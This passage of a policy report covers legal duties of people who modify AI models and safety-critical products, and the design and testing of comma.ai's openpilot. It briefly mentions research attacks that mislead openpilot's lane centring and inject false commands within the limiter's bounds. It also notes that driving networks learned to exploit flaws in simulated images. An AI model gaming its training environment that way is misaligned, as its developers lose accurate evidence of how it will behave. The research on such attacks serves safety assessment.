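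The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications are likely to meet its threshold, which it calls forward-looking. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a modification below it had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third figure as the specific test. A hobbyist who read that would reasonably conclude that they had no duties.

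Even a modifier above the threshold would usually not have to prove that the model is safe. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document the modification, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Open-source releases are exempt from most of the documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce those risks. The Commission shifts that duty to a modifier above the threshold on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen such a big change. This suggests that the original provider should anticipate smaller changes in its own assessment, including removal of safeguards that takes few resources.

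The compute test is also separate from the rules for high-risk systems. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand CVs and sells it as a recruitment tool is the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used. The gap in legal responsibility is widest for modified models that people publish without a particular intended use.

### Machines that owners alter for themselves

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines substantial modification more concretely. Such a modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The altered machine must also need either new guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

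An engineer can apply this test by looking at the machine. Suppose a factory loads new software onto a robot arm so that it moves faster. If workers can no longer get out of its way in time, and the factory must add a sensor wired into the robot's emergency stop, the modification is substantial. The test would be much harder to apply to a language model, which has no agreed list of guards.

Under Article 18, whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the machine, or for the affected part of a larger assembly. They must carry out the appropriate conformity assessment and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies. The factory in the example has these duties even though it never sells the robot.

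A non-professional user who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use does not count as a manufacturer. They may, for example, rewrite the software of a robotic lawnmower for their own garden without producing a technical file, but a landscaping company that did the same to its fleet could not rely on this exemption. The exemption spares hobbyists requirements that hardly any of them could meet. It does not protect people or animals the mower might injure, so those injuries are left to liability law.

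Article 25 of the AI Act might have led to a different result for some of these machines, but since the Digital Omnibus it no longer applies to them directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect a list of AI Act provisions on matters such as risk management, quality systems and incident reports. The list omits Article 25, so Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation will presumably still determine who counts as the manufacturer.

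### Who pays when a modified product injures someone

The Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it states outright that software, including AI systems, is a product.

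Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. If the relevant safety law defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition, so the AI Act's definition would apply to a high-risk AI system. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

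The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. If a workshop adds a driving computer to a customer's car and the car later leaves the road, the workshop might avoid liability by showing that a faulty tyre from the factory caused the accident. Its defence would be much weaker if the computer had steered correctly for the original suspension but the workshop had also lowered the car. The company that made the computer would be a manufacturer in its own right.

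If the injured person shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A certificate does not create an equivalent presumption for the manufacturer, since a product can comply with every rule and still be defective.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a fork of openpilot for free would probably not be liable under it, but a company that sold devices with that fork installed would be, because a manufacturer is responsible for the open-source components it builds into a commercial product.

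Suppose a driver buys a device from one company and installs a volunteer's fork on it. The directive does not cover the volunteer. The seller can argue that the defect arose after the sale and outside its control. The directive's rule on modifiers appears to require a commercial activity, and the driver made the change privately. An injured cyclist might therefore have nobody to sue under the directive, unless the device was defective as sold, for example because it lacked protection against a misuse that its maker could easily foresee. The cyclist would still have ordinary claims against the driver, and in practice against the driver's insurer.

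The same exclusion could cover many fine-tuned models that individuals upload for free. Insurance is much less likely to fill the gap for these models, because no law requires people to insure a language model.

### Repair, remanufacture and reuse of medical devices

American medical-device law has long dealt with third parties altering other companies' products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing. Servicing returns a device to its original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications, for its original use. Under the federal quality rules, a remanufacturer does something to a finished device that "significantly changes the finished device's performance or safety specifications, or intended use".

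Replacing a worn battery in an infusion pump with an equivalent one is servicing, but altering the pump so that it can deliver a drug faster than its specifications allow is likely to be remanufacturing. In guidance from May 2024, the FDA tells companies to assess their changes individually and cumulatively, because several small changes can add up to a significant one, and to record the reasons for their decision.

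The FDA treats software more strictly. Running diagnostics or installing the manufacturer's update is generally servicing, but the FDA considers many other software changes likely to be remanufacturing, since they can affect how the whole device works. Like a manufacturer, a remanufacturer must register with the FDA, run a quality system, and report injuries and malfunctions, and it may need new marketing clearance.

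The specifications are a clearer baseline than what the first provider foresaw, which is the AI Act's test. But outsiders often don't have the specifications, so a repair company may have to measure a working device to find out what it is supposed to do.

Companies that reprocess single-use medical devices show that a third party can take on all of a manufacturer's regulatory duties. They collect used instruments such as heart catheters from hospitals, clean, test and sterilise them, and sell them back. The original manufacturer designed the instrument for one patient and may well object to its reuse. Since 2000 the FDA's policy has been to hold these companies, and hospitals that do the same work, to the same requirements as the original manufacturer.

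In 2002 Congress added a requirement that reprocessors submit validation data on cleaning, sterilisation and function for the types of device that the FDA lists. The data must show that a device reprocessed the maximum number of times the company intends is still substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If the company intends to reprocess a device five times, it must test devices that have been reprocessed five times. The product must also identify the reprocessor, so a surgeon who finds a fault knows whom to contact.

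This arrangement has all five parts of a certificate and doesn't depend on the original manufacturer's consent. It works partly because a catheter has a limited function, and a laboratory can compare a reprocessed catheter's electrical and mechanical properties with those of a new one. Reprocessors are also established companies with a product to sell. Community-built insulin software followed a similar route when the non-profit Tidepool took on the manufacturer's role and obtained clearance for its version.

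### Changes approved in advance

A device manufacturer that often retrains its software could face a new FDA review each time. In December 2022, Congress addressed this by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

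The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan for modifying a device describe the specific modifications and set out a protocol for developing and testing them. The plan should also assess their benefits and risks, including how one modification might affect another.

For example, a company might sell software that marks possible fractures on X-rays, and expect to retrain it for new models of scanner. Its plan would list those scanners and state how the company will collect the images. It would also specify a separate test set and a minimum performance, perhaps that the new version must miss no more fractures than the old one in any age group. The company cannot release a retrained version under the plan if it fails this test. The plan would not cover retraining the software to detect tumours as well, because that would be a new use.

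An outsider cannot use the manufacturer's plan, because it is part of that manufacturer's marketing authorisation and relies on the manufacturer's data, test procedures and quality system. A hospital or software company that retrained the fracture detector on its own initiative could be a remanufacturer, even if it followed the protocol exactly. It could seek authorisation for its own version and include its own plan for later changes. The original manufacturer could also hire a contractor to do the retraining, but would remain responsible for the result.

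The EU's AI Act perhaps leaves more room for third-party changes. Its definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment, and does not specify who must make them. A provider could in theory test a range of customer fine-tunes in advance and allow any within that range. Few providers would have much reason to do this for customers they had never met, and the range would have to be narrow enough to test.

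### American state laws on frontier models

Two American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and neither law is likely to apply to an ordinary modifier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is about 140 times the compute used to train the model in the worked example.

The law places its duties on a "frontier developer", who must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. A person who downloads a frontier model and uses 10¹⁸ operations to modify it has not done that, even though the law counts the compute for the original training together with that for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The developer of a frontier model, however, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version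 of it.

The Californian law's strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure after amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. Both laws target companies that train frontier models.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt expressly with modifiers. It would have treated someone as the developer if they fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It would also have required original developers to guard against severe harm from copies that others had modified below those thresholds. This second rule was among the most contentious for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that other people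 have copied.

### Should the law regulate modifiers directly?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether governments should place duties directly on people who fine-tune or otherwise modify foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's argument for such duties is that a modifier can make a model more capable or weaken its safety features. Rules that bind only the original developer may then achieve little, because someone else made the dangerous version.

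They also raise practical objections. Modifiers are numerous and range from large companies to students, so regulating all of them could overwhelm the authorities and discourage useful work. Many also can't assess the model properly without information from the original developer. The AI Act's duty to cooperate is meant to solve this problem, but the exception for providers who rule out high-risk use weakens that duty.

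The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risk from modifications. How well this would work depends mainly on whether the developer still controls the weights. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can inspect customers' training data, test the resulting model and close an account. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, or by fine-tuning the model itself to see what an attacker could achieve. If the results are bad enough, the developer's remaining option is to keep the weights private.

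Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for original developers will have to be central. They also suggest voluntary guidance for modifiers and clearer rules on when modifiers are liable for harm, and they allow for direct regulation where a modifier could raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order of priorities seems sensible for the many harmless fine-tunes. But liability rules will probably be less effective in Europe than they hope, because the Product Liability Directive excludes non-commercial open-source software and anonymous uploaders are difficult to sue anyway.

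The objection that there are too many modifiers to supervise is also weaker for those who sell a product for a definite use. The FDA concentrates on people who significantly change a medical device rather than trying to supervise everyone who opens one. A legislature could likewise attach duties to a modified model's use, or to the deliberate removal of its safeguards, and ignore most other fine-tuning. To enforce a rule about safeguards, someone would still have to identify the modifier and test the model, and a person who publishes weights under a pseudonym has little reason to help with either.

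## How openpilot works and what tests of it have found

Anyone legally responsible for an add-on driving system would need evidence of how it behaves. Outsiders can collect much of that evidence for openpilot because comma.ai publishes the code and research groups have run it in simulators and on a real car. comma.ai has been especially thorough in testing the small program in openpilot that blocks dangerous commands. But Lambert reports that all five crashes under federal investigation were into stopped vehicles, which raises the question of whether the system brakes when it should.

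### From camera image to steering command

openpilot uses a device on the windscreen to film the road in a narrow and a wide view. A neural network uses the images to estimate where the lane lines, road edges and other cars are. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's notes on a 2026 release, these estimates are mostly for display, though the speed control can fall back on the estimated position of the car ahead. A second, smaller network controls steering and acceleration, using the last two seconds of driving, sampled at five frames per second.

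Earlier versions of openpilot had more separate stages. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a conventional planning program that used data about the surroundings to calculate a path, which a simpler controller then followed. Newer versions do more of this work in neural networks.

The rest is ordinary control engineering. The RAV4's axles are 2.69 metres apart, so its front wheels must turn by about 2.69 ÷ 500 = 0.0054 radians, or 0.3 degrees, to follow the bend. The steering wheel turns 14.3 times as far, about 4.4 degrees (ignoring tyre slip). This car accepts commands for steering force rather than angle, so the control program estimates the force needed, measures the car's response and corrects the estimate. It repeats this 100 times a second, according to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026).

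Code specific to the car then puts the command into the same kind of message that Toyota's own lane-keeping system sends. The car's computers exchange these messages over internal networks called CAN buses. Comma.ai explains in *opendbc*, the documentation of its car-interface library, that its wiring harness splits one of these networks and sends openpilot's messages into it. The power steering responds to them as it would to messages from the factory system.

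comma.ai changes both the networks and how it trains them from release to release. For version 0.11, it first trained a simulator, a neural network with 2 billion parameters, on 2.5 million minutes of recorded driving. The driving network then learned by practising in video that the simulator generated. comma.ai had found that networks trained in its older, hand-coded simulators learned to exploit flaws in the simulated images. Outside testers who rely on a simulator have a similar problem, because a network that drives well in artificial images may not drive well on a road.

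### The separate safety limiter

Each command must pass a safety limiter before it reaches the car. The limiter is a much simpler program than the main software and runs on its own microcontroller, which comma.ai calls the panda. It checks each message from the main software against fixed bounds, without analyzing the road, and blocks any message that falls outside them.

At power-up the limiter keeps the connection silent until the main software selects the safety mode for the car. It then lets control messages through only while a variable called "controls_allowed" is true. The variable becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* adds that pressing the brake must always make it false immediately. comma.ai now treats the accelerator less strictly. An old copy of *openpilot Safety* said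 the driver could retake control with either pedal, but the current statement, *Safety*, lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button.

Other checks limit the size of a command and how fast it can change. On many Toyotas, a steering command is a number between −1,500 and 1,500, and openpilot may increase it by at most 15 every hundredth of a second, so going from zero to full force takes at least one second. If a fault made the main software raise the command from 100 to 600 in one step, the limiter would discard the message.

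comma.ai says that it follows ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, in setting these bounds. At the steering limit, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways, which corresponds to a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. The worst fault that the limiter permits could therefore put a wheel over the line in under a second. A driver with hands on the wheel might just catch that, but a driver looking at a phone would not.

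comma.ai applies MISRA C:2012, a strict set of rules for writing safety-critical programs in the language C, to this code. An automatic checker looks for violations, and each supported variant of car has its own tests. Those tests must run every line of the safety code. comma.ai also checks the tests themselves by mutation testing, in which a program inserts small errors into the code to see whether the tests catch them. Version 0.11 cut this from 45 minutes to 30 seconds, so developers can afford to do it after every change.

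Such thorough testing is possible because most of the checks compare a value with a threshold. If the limit is 1,500, a tester needs to try values just below, at and just above it, and gains little from trying the thousands of others. There is no similar shortcut for testing a neural network that receives millions of different images. The tests show that the program enforces the bounds written into it, but somebody still has to establish that those bounds suit the steering and brakes of a particular car.

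comma.ai also says that it observes the guidelines of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which deals with hazards from faults in electronics and software. It reports that it has analysed the hazards and possible failures, and that it tests each release in software, on hardware and in cars. There is a public model for the first of these steps, since NHTSA sponsored a study that took a generic lane-centring system through the standard's concept phase. But observing guidelines is not certification, even in the wide sense that includes a maker's own declaration. *Safety* names no independent assessor, and comma.ai provides openpilot "with no warranty of fitness for any purpose".

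### Braking that never comes

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai says that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. That is reasonable if functional safety means that a fault cannot make the car swerve or ignore the brake pedal. But the claim doesn't cover a network that works as designed and still fails to recognise a stopped lorry. A separate industry standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind, and comma.ai's safety statement does not mention it.

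The braking limit shows why this matters. On Toyotas, openpilot may ask for a deceleration of at most 3.5 m/s², while a driver who brakes hard on a dry road can reach about 8 m/s². The distance needed to stop is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, the capped system needs

31.3² ÷ (2 × 3.5) ≈ 140 metres,

and the driver needs about 61 metres, not counting the time to react.

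| Deceleration from 70 mph | Distance to stop | Speed after 61 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (hard braking by the driver) | 61 m | 0 mph |
| 3.5 m/s² (openpilot's cap) | 140 m | about 53 mph |
| None (no braking command) | never stops | 70 mph |

At this speed, openpilot would have to recognise a stationary car from more than 140 metres away to stop behind it without help. If it began braking at 100 metres, it would hit the car at about 37 mph.

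The cap on braking limits the danger from false alarms. If the network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, one second of braking at 8 m/s² would slow the car by 18 mph in front of any following traffic. At 3.5 m/s², it would slow by about 8 mph. A higher cap would make real emergencies more survivable but false alarms more dangerous, so the right cap depends on how often each occurs.

Factory systems make a similar compromise. In *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied the limits in openpilot's code. They then examined drives in which a Tesla Model X, a Honda Civic and a Toyota Prius, using their factory cruise control, followed a human driver who slowed down, held the lower speed and accelerated again. The factory systems also appeared to cap their braking, with lower caps at higher speeds. Zhou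 and colleagues suspect this is for comfort, and warn that capped braking can leave dangerously small gaps or cause crashes. Tesla also tells owners, in *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, that its cruise control may be inadequate because of "limited braking capability".

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. Raising the cap would not help, because a limiter can block a dangerous command but cannot supply a braking command that the network never gives. comma.ai's principle that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option" holds only if the driver is watching. The company discloses this weakness in *Limitations*, which lists stationary vehicles in the lane, and the moment when the car ahead moves aside to reveal one, among the conditions in which its speed control may not work as intended.

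### Which cars keep their emergency braking

A car's factory automatic emergency braking could slow or stop the car when both openpilot and the driver miss an obstacle. Whether it stays active depends on the car and the software version. In *Integration with Stock Features*, comma.ai says that openpilot "should preserve" emergency braking, even on cars where openpilot replaces the factory cruise control.

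The footnotes to *Supported Cars*, a list of 332 models, describe exceptions in which openpilot disables factory safety systems. On many Hondas and Acuras, openpilot offers its own speed control as an early test feature. Switching it on disables Honda's whole collision-mitigation system, including emergency braking and forward-collision warnings. On Subarus, the same feature disables all of EyeSight, the factory safety system. The switch appears only in development versions such as "nightly-dev", not in the ordinary release. Forks may offer different features, so a driver would have to check each fork. The lack of a footnote for other makes doesn't prove that emergency braking keeps working on them.

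openpilot has no equivalent of its own to fall back on. *opendbc* places automatic emergency braking among comma.ai's longer-term plans.

Openpilot can work differently on different model years of the same car. On a 2016–18 Honda Civic, the ordinary release of openpilot controls the speed. On a 2019–21 Civic, the factory cruise control controls it unless the owner installs a development version and turns on the test feature, which also removes emergency braking. A safety finding for "openpilot on a Honda Civic" would therefore be too vague to use.

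### How the camera monitors the driver

Because so much depends on the driver, openpilot monitors them with a second camera that faces into the cabin. A neural network estimates which way the driver is looking and whether they are holding a phone. If the driver appears distracted, the system gives escalating warnings, and drivers who ignore them may temporarily lose access to openpilot.

comma.ai warns in *Limitations* that the monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. Darkness and bright light make it less reliable, as does a face partly out of view. A driver can also look straight ahead while thinking about something else, which is hard for any camera to detect.

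In 2026 comma.ai improved its detection of handheld phones, compared 71 devices before and after the change, and reported a significant drop in phone use while openpilot was on. The company scored both periods with the same detector, so the drop isn't simply due to counting phones differently. However, the study had no comparison group, the later period covered only 20 days, and all the devices ran development versions, whose users may not be typical.

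Driver monitoring is part of the main software, while a separate limiter enforces the limits on steering and braking. The limiter will not stop the car from steering itself if the driver falls asleep. Someone who edits the main software can therefore weaken the monitoring without changing the limiter.

### What comma.ai asks of forks

comma.ai sets conditions for people who publish altered versions. According to *Safety*, a fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation, which look for steering or acceleration beyond what the system should produce. If a fork changes the limiter's code, it may not use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for its own changes and pass them all. comma.ai threatens to ban forks that break these rules, along with their users, from its servers.

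This private rule has some of the parts of a certificate. It sets a test with a pass mark for the limiter and makes the person who made the change responsible for testing. But comma.ai doesn't require an independent body to confirm the result, and a ban affects only people who want to use the company's servers, because the software that runs the car is already on the device. Anyone can also compile limiter firmware with the unrestricted mode that comma.ai switches off in its releases.

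The larger weakness is that a fork could install a driving network that is much worse at detecting stopped cars and still comply with comma.ai's rules. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai invites people to "mess with models, UI, tuning, controls, device hardware, or sensors" as long as they leave the limiter and driver monitoring alone. The company acknowledges that safety overall is "a holistic thing", but it sets no pass mark for the parts people may change.

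### Tests on roads and rollers

The best-known assessment is a 2020 comparison of driver-assistance systems by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation. openpilot came first, ahead of Tesla's Autopilot (*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, 2021), with a score of 78 (*VSRQ*, 2023). Consumer Reports considered ease of use and how well each system kept drivers engaged, as well as the driving itself, so the ranking was not an estimate of crash risk. comma.ai has since replaced both the hardware and the driving network, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

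In a more controlled experiment, described in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) mounted a 2019 RAV4 on rollers that let its wheels turn and steer. A laptop ran a modified openpilot 0.8.13 and fed it images from CARLA, a driving simulator. openpilot sent commands to the real car, and measurements of that car's wheel speeds and steering moved the virtual car. The test therefore included the delays of a real steering motor and brakes without endangering anyone.

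The researchers tested following another vehicle and stopping behind a stationary one, at night, in rain and fog, and in sun glare, among other conditions. The vehicle ahead was either a saloon car or an ambulance. They repeated the tests with a simulated car in place of the RAV4, and report that the two cars responded very differently to identical stimuli, so the results of the many studies that use no real car may not carry over to the road. In a third version, they moved the virtual car along a fixed path and recorded only what the neural network perceived, which helps to separate perception errors from the car's response.

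Beck and colleagues had also switched off the radar, which openpilot uses on many cars to help detect vehicles ahead, so their results concern vision alone. They also did few runs, three for each following condition and five for each stopping condition. If a system passes all *n* runs, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For five runs this is 45 per cent. Five perfect stops would be encouraging, but they wouldn't be enough to distinguish a reliable system from one that fails a third of the time.

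comma.ai has added a road test of how accurately a car carries out steering commands. On a straight, level road at 20 and 30 mph, openpilot commands short sideways accelerations and a gentle weave, each three times, and records the response. In one published comparison, a Tesla Model Y followed the weave closely, while a Kia EV6 could not turn its steering fast enough to keep up.

### Tests in simulators

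Simulators allow far more test runs but are less realistic, and connecting openpilot to one takes some work. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a "fake" camera driver that supplies artificial images. It also notes two complications: driver monitoring disengages the system when nobody is watching the road, and most cars equipped with openpilot have a radar that a simulator must replace. Each workaround makes the tested system a little less like the one people use.

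The tests vary widely in content. *ScenarioNet* (2023) ran openpilot through four everyday situations, including a right turn and a stop at traffic lights, and it handled all of them. The purpose was to demonstrate a simulation platform, so the result is not strong evidence of safety. It also seems to conflict with comma.ai's warning in *Limitations* that openpilot does not detect traffic lights. The choice of mode might explain the difference. In the standard mode, openpilot mostly holds a set speed and follows the car ahead, while in Experimental mode the neural network sets the speed. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai planned to make the network's speed control standard in version 1.0. Until then, the same release could give different test results depending on the mode, so a report should state which mode was on.

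*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tests openpilot in CARLA on three-dimensional road scenes with visual effects that make lane markings hard to interpret. It evaluates the system by its final driving decisions, which is more useful than counting correctly detected lane lines because a brief perception error might not move the car at all. comma.ai acknowledges this hazard, listing shadows, tar marks and road cracks among the conditions that can impair lane centring.

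Other researchers have studied deliberate interference. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) used a simulator to test whether changing the road's appearance could mislead openpilot's lane centring. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) examined false commands inside version 0.8.9 of the software. The simulator setup did not run the limiter, so the researchers kept their false commands within the limiter's bounds. A command of permitted size can still be dangerous at the wrong moment, whether it comes from an attack or an accidental fault. Both studies provide evidence about what an attacker might achieve, but little about how often ordinary drivers get into trouble.

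comma.ai's evidence for its newest network is of another kind. It reports that version 0.11 settles at a suitable motorway speed more reliably than earlier versions and reacts noticeably better around parked cars. To support this, it shows simulated drives and the growing share of driving in which users choose Experimental mode. People might well prefer a mode because it is smoother or more convenient, so the second measure says more about satisfaction than about safety.

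### What carries over to another car, release or fork

The different tests become out of date for different reasons.

| Evidence | Another car model | A new release | A fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the limiter's code | Needs its own bounds and tests | Computers can repeat them in minutes | Still valid if the fork leaves the limiter and its firmware alone |
| Consumer Reports, 2020 | Weak guide | Says little about today's network | Says nothing about the changes |
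| Beck and colleagues' RAV4 on rollers | Vision results may carry over; steering and braking responses may not | Needs repeating with the new network | Needs repeating if the network or controls differ |
| Simulator studies | Useful for what the network sees, weak for how the car responds | Cheap to repeat | Must run the fork itself |
| comma.ai's steering manoeuvres | Needs repeating on each model | Carries over if the control code is the same | Carries over only if the fork keeps the same control code |

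The steering comparison and the list of supported cars also suggest how a tester could choose a worst case, as the rules for brake pads require. The tester could group the 332 models by properties such as how fast the steering responds, whether openpilot or the factory system controls the brakes, and whether emergency braking stays on, then test the least favourable car in each group. The grouping would need checking, since nobody has shown that these properties capture everything important.

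The most obvious missing test is of the current release, on several models of car, approaching a stopped vehicle at motorway speed. A test track with a soft dummy car would be enough. By the same formula as before, 59 successful stops in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than about one time in twenty under those conditions. That is a modest standard for a motorway. A fork with a different driving network would have to repeat the tests.

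## What US regulators did about driver-assistance add-ons

No American regulator requires a company to show, before sale, that its driver-assistance system will brake for a stopped car, whether the system is openpilot or one that Ford or Tesla builds into its own cars. NHTSA has therefore acted on add-ons only after a company had announced a product, sold it or had a crash to report.

### The law on equipment and alterations

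Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, but none covers Level 2 driver assistance, so carmakers don't have to certify how well a new model keeps to its lane. NHTSA relies instead on its power over safety defects. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), on crash reporting, treats Level 2 systems and the software that controls a vehicle as "motor vehicle equipment". The maker of an add-on must therefore report and remedy safety defects, as a carmaker must.

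NHTSA had already taken this position in an enforcement bulletin in September 2016. The agency added that a system that lets drivers give up control could be unreasonably dangerous if it did not allow for the foreseeable case of a distracted driver having to retake control. Telling drivers to pay attention is therefore not enough for a company to rule out a defect.

Federal law also bars manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling a feature that a carmaker installed to meet a federal standard. It does not stop owners from doing this to their own cars, though state law may. This distinction matters because buyers can fit a comma device themselves. According to 汽车商业评论, the owner removes some trim near the mirror, unplugs the factory camera, connects the wiring harness and fixes the device to the windscreen. comma.ai estimates that this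 takes about 15 minutes.

The rule applies to workshops, but it protects only features that a standard requires. Most carmakers introduced automatic emergency braking under a voluntary commitment, and the standard NHTSA issued for it in 2024 does not require compliance until September 2029. Today a workshop could probably install a development version of openpilot that switches off a Honda's emergency braking without breaking the rule, although anyone injured as a result could still sue.

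A business that alters a certified car before its first retail sale must certify that the car still meets every standard the change affects. The rule exempts "readily attachable" components such as mirrors and tyres, and a windscreen device with a plug-in harness might well qualify. If it didn't, the business would have to consider the standards for brakes and controls, but would have no standard for certifying the steering computer. Federal law restricts owners least, although they have the fewest means of testing the change.

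### The comma one, 2016

George Hotz founded comma.ai in 2015 and the following year announced the comma one, a $999 kit that would steer and brake certain cars on motorways. On 27 October 2016, before the company had shipped any kits, NHTSA sent it a letter with a special order, which is a legally binding demand for information.

The order contained 15 questions. NHTSA asked how buyers would install the kit, how it worked, and what comma.ai had done to make it safe. The safety questions included which cars the kit suited, under what conditions, and what testing supported those answers. The company had two weeks to reply and faced fines of up to $21,000 a day if it did not.

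NHTSA said it was concerned about the safety of comma one customers and other road users, and strongly encouraged comma.ai to delay sales until the company could ensure that the product was safe. It did not forbid the product, which did not need its approval, and it had neither tested a unit nor found a defect. comma.ai had said that drivers would remain responsible for driving, but NHTSA replied that some would very likely use the product beyond its intended purpose.

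Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day. He complained on Twitter that NHTSA had made threats in its first contact with him and had not attempted a dialogue. He added that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, comma.ai published the openpilot code and an early hardware design for anyone to use.

The objection has some force, because a two-week deadline backed by daily fines is a harsh first contact for a small company that hasn't sold anything. But any maker of a steering system ought to be able to answer the regulator's questions before its first sale, and answering them would not have required Hotz to stop.

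The outcome was also poor for NHTSA. Before the letter, one company was about to sell one product to customers it could identify, but afterwards anyone could build and alter the system. It is now difficult to establish which software a crashed car was running, which 汽车商业评论 attributes to the open-source release, though Hotz might have published the code anyway. comma.ai later returned to selling finished devices, on which owners install openpilot or another program. Lambert calls the 2026 investigation the company's biggest regulatory problem since the comma one.

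### Autopilot Buddy, 2018

In June 2018 NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the main American distributor of a much simpler product, Autopilot Buddy. This magnetic weight imitated a hand on a Tesla's steering wheel, so the car stopped warning drivers who had let go. NHTSA told the distributor to stop marketing, selling and distributing the device, and to confirm by the end of the month that it had done so.

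NHTSA was rightly firmer with Autopilot Buddy than it had been with comma.ai, because Autopilot Buddy was dangerous when it worked as advertised. The comma one might have turned out to be safe, so evidence about its performance mattered.

Within months of the letter, the seller relaunched the weight as a phone mount. A rule about a product's purpose is hard to apply when the same piece of metal can hold a phone and defeat a sensor, because the seller can claim a different purpose. Tesla later began monitoring drivers through a cabin camera, which was probably more effective than the letter because a weight on the wheel cannot defeat it.

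If a volunteer using a pseudonym published a free fork of openpilot that weakened driver monitoring, NHTSA would have no distributor to write to.

### How NHTSA learns about crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes. A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company has five days to report after it learns of the crash. The fine for failing to respond is up to $27,874 per violation per day.

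The order counts a system as "engaged" even if the car rejected an attempt to switch it on, or the driver had cancelled it some time before impact. A report that lists the system as engaged therefore doesn't establish that it was steering or braking when the car crashed.

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Many Level 2 cars record little about the system and send even less to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer may have to rely on the owner to say the system was on. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. Ford learned of one after two weeks, from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. NHTSA warns that a company with good data connections may report more crashes because it hears of more, and that the figures aren't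 adjusted for how many cars a company has on the road or how far they travel.

comma.ai may be better informed than some carmakers. 汽车商业评论 reports that openpilot uploads some driving data by default, although users can turn this off. A fork could send its data elsewhere or keep none.

Forks also complicate who must report a crash. The order covers cars fitted with any equipment from a named company, so a crash in a car with a comma device would seem to count whatever software the device was running. NHTSA defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops such equipment, including an individual, but only companies named in the order's service list must report. A volunteer who publishes a fork will rarely be on that list.

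### The investigation of September 2026

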